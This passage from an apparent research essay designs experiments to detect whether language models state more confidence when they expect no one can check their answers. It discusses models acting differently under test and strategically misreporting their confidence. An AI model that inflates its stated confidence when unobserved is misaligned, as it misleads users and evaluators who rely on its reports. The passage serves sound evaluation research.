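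The exam wording also included instructions to show work and take care, so the model may have reasoned at greater length because it was following them. Ahmed and colleagues counted hedges and refusals, which are rough signs of confidence, but did not compare stated probabilities with accuracy. The study therefore shows that wording can change how cautious a model sounds, but it does not show whether the model's calibration is worse outside tests.

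### Hiding test questions in ordinary work

One remedy is to make test questions indistinguishable from real ones. An evaluator could take questions with sealed answers, such as unpublished lemmas, randomly assign half of them to an openly announced test, and mix the rest into the model's ordinary work without announcement, with the same tools and style of request. Suppose the model gives 90% confidence to 200 answers in each half, and 172 (86%) are right in the open test but only 140 (70%) in the ordinary work. The 16-point difference is about four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

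She should also check that the model can't recognize the hidden questions, for example by asking it in separate sessions to pick them out. If it does much better than chance, a finding of equal calibration is weak evidence.

This method hides the test but not the kind of question being asked. A lemma with a five-page proof may look verifiable by a specialist, whereas a famous open conjecture does not. A model could treat both halves of the experiment as checkable and still be overconfident about the conjecture.

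### Changing who can check the answer

The evaluator can test the effect of checkability more directly by keeping the question the same and changing what she tells the model about grading. If she does this before the model answers, the prospect of a grade may increase the model's effort and therefore its accuracy, which would justify higher confidence. She should therefore collect the answers first. Then, in new conversations, she shows the model each question with its finished answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. She tells the model in half of these conversations that an expert will grade the answer, and in the other half that nobody will.

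This comparison needs no answer key, so an evaluator can run it on questions whose answers she cannot check. Suppose a model's average confidence in the same 400 answers is 71% when it expects grading and 84% when it does not. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so it must differ from at least one of these averages by at least 6.5 percentage points. Because expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, at least one set of confidences has an ECE of 0.065 or more. The comparison does not show which set is worse, and both could be far too high.

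The evaluator could also vary the reader by telling the model that the person asking can or cannot check the answer. The chance that a finished answer is correct doesn't depend on who reads it. But the wording must not reveal anything about the question. Saying that one reader has a verified solution also reveals that the problem has a solution, which could reasonably raise the model's confidence. Both versions should therefore mention that a verified solution exists and differ only in whether the reader can see it. This works only for solved problems. For open problems, the evaluator could vary whether the reader has the time and training to check a proof.

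Small changes in wording that have nothing to do with checking can also shift confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), rephrasing the confidence question changed the measured overconfidence of four out of five models by less than 10 points. A five-point difference between graded and ungraded prompts could therefore be an effect of phrasing. *Look It Up* (2025) found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the scores from two equivalent prompts given to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. These correlations suggest that the two prompts rank answers similarly, but one prompt could still produce consistently higher scores. The evaluator needs several phrasings of each statement, and the difference between graded and ungraded versions should clearly exceed the differences among phrasings.

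The answer format also has to stay the same across graded and ungraded prompts. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it chose a number. If a model gave its confidence as a number for graded prompts and in a sentence for ungraded ones, the format alone could produce a large difference.

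No published experiment appears to have measured how stated confidence changes when evaluators cannot check the answers. *The Confidence Game* (2026) concerns a related subject, strategic miscalibration when people delegate work to AI. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports numerical results on verification, but its conditions seem to differ in what the answering model itself could verify. Models recorded an answer and a confidence, then received a claim from another agent. When they kept their answer, their confidence rose by an average of 3.2 points with full verification and 10.6 points with restricted verification. These results, which the paper labels exploratory, suggest that a model may become more confident when it has less opportunity to check. They do not measure whether a model states more confidence when the reader cannot check.

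### Misreporting and failure to generalise

If a model is calibrated on checkable answers but overconfident on others, it may have learned which features of familiar questions go with mistakes but be unable to find similar signs in research problems. Or it may have a more accurate estimate of its chance of being right but state a higher number because it expects no penalty. Calibration scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, since both predict the same stated confidences and the same errors.

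The comparison with fixed answers helps because changing only the reader leaves the question equally familiar to the model. But a difference between the two conditions would not prove that the model was being deceptive. Most calibration training probably uses prompts that look like exams, so a model could learn to give careful confidence estimates after such prompts and revert to its earlier behavior on other prompts, without aiming to mislead the reader.

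Research on strategic communication suggests a way to rule out ignorance as the reason for an inaccurate answer. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers give the model the relevant facts as text and an incentive to misreport them. The planted urn questions serve the same purpose for confidence because the evaluator can calculate the right probability. If a model states 67% to a reader who can do the calculation and 90% to one who cannot, it was evidently able to find the right number. Its confidence in a long proof is harder to judge because the model may have no accurate estimate to conceal.

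The model's other behaviour, such as abstaining, may also be evidence of its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first measured models' confidence in their answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then used both token probabilities and stated ratings to predict when the models would abstain. An evaluator could let the model abstain in the comparison of readers and state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes. With the 3-point penalty from the section on expert-written questions, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 75%.

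Suppose the model tells a reader who can't check its answer that it is 90% sure, but declines to submit the same answer under this scoring rule. The two responses conflict. If they agree when the reader can check the answer, the stated confidence is probably what changed. That would be fairly strong evidence of misreporting, although the scoring rule makes the situation look like a test.

The two problems call for different training. If a model fails to generalise, developers can add more varied labelled questions and more examples of low confidence, as CalibSFT does. If it has instead learned to treat gradable answers differently, more training on openly graded questions could reinforce that habit. Developers would then have to hide which answers they grade, and include questions that look impossible to check but have sealed answers.
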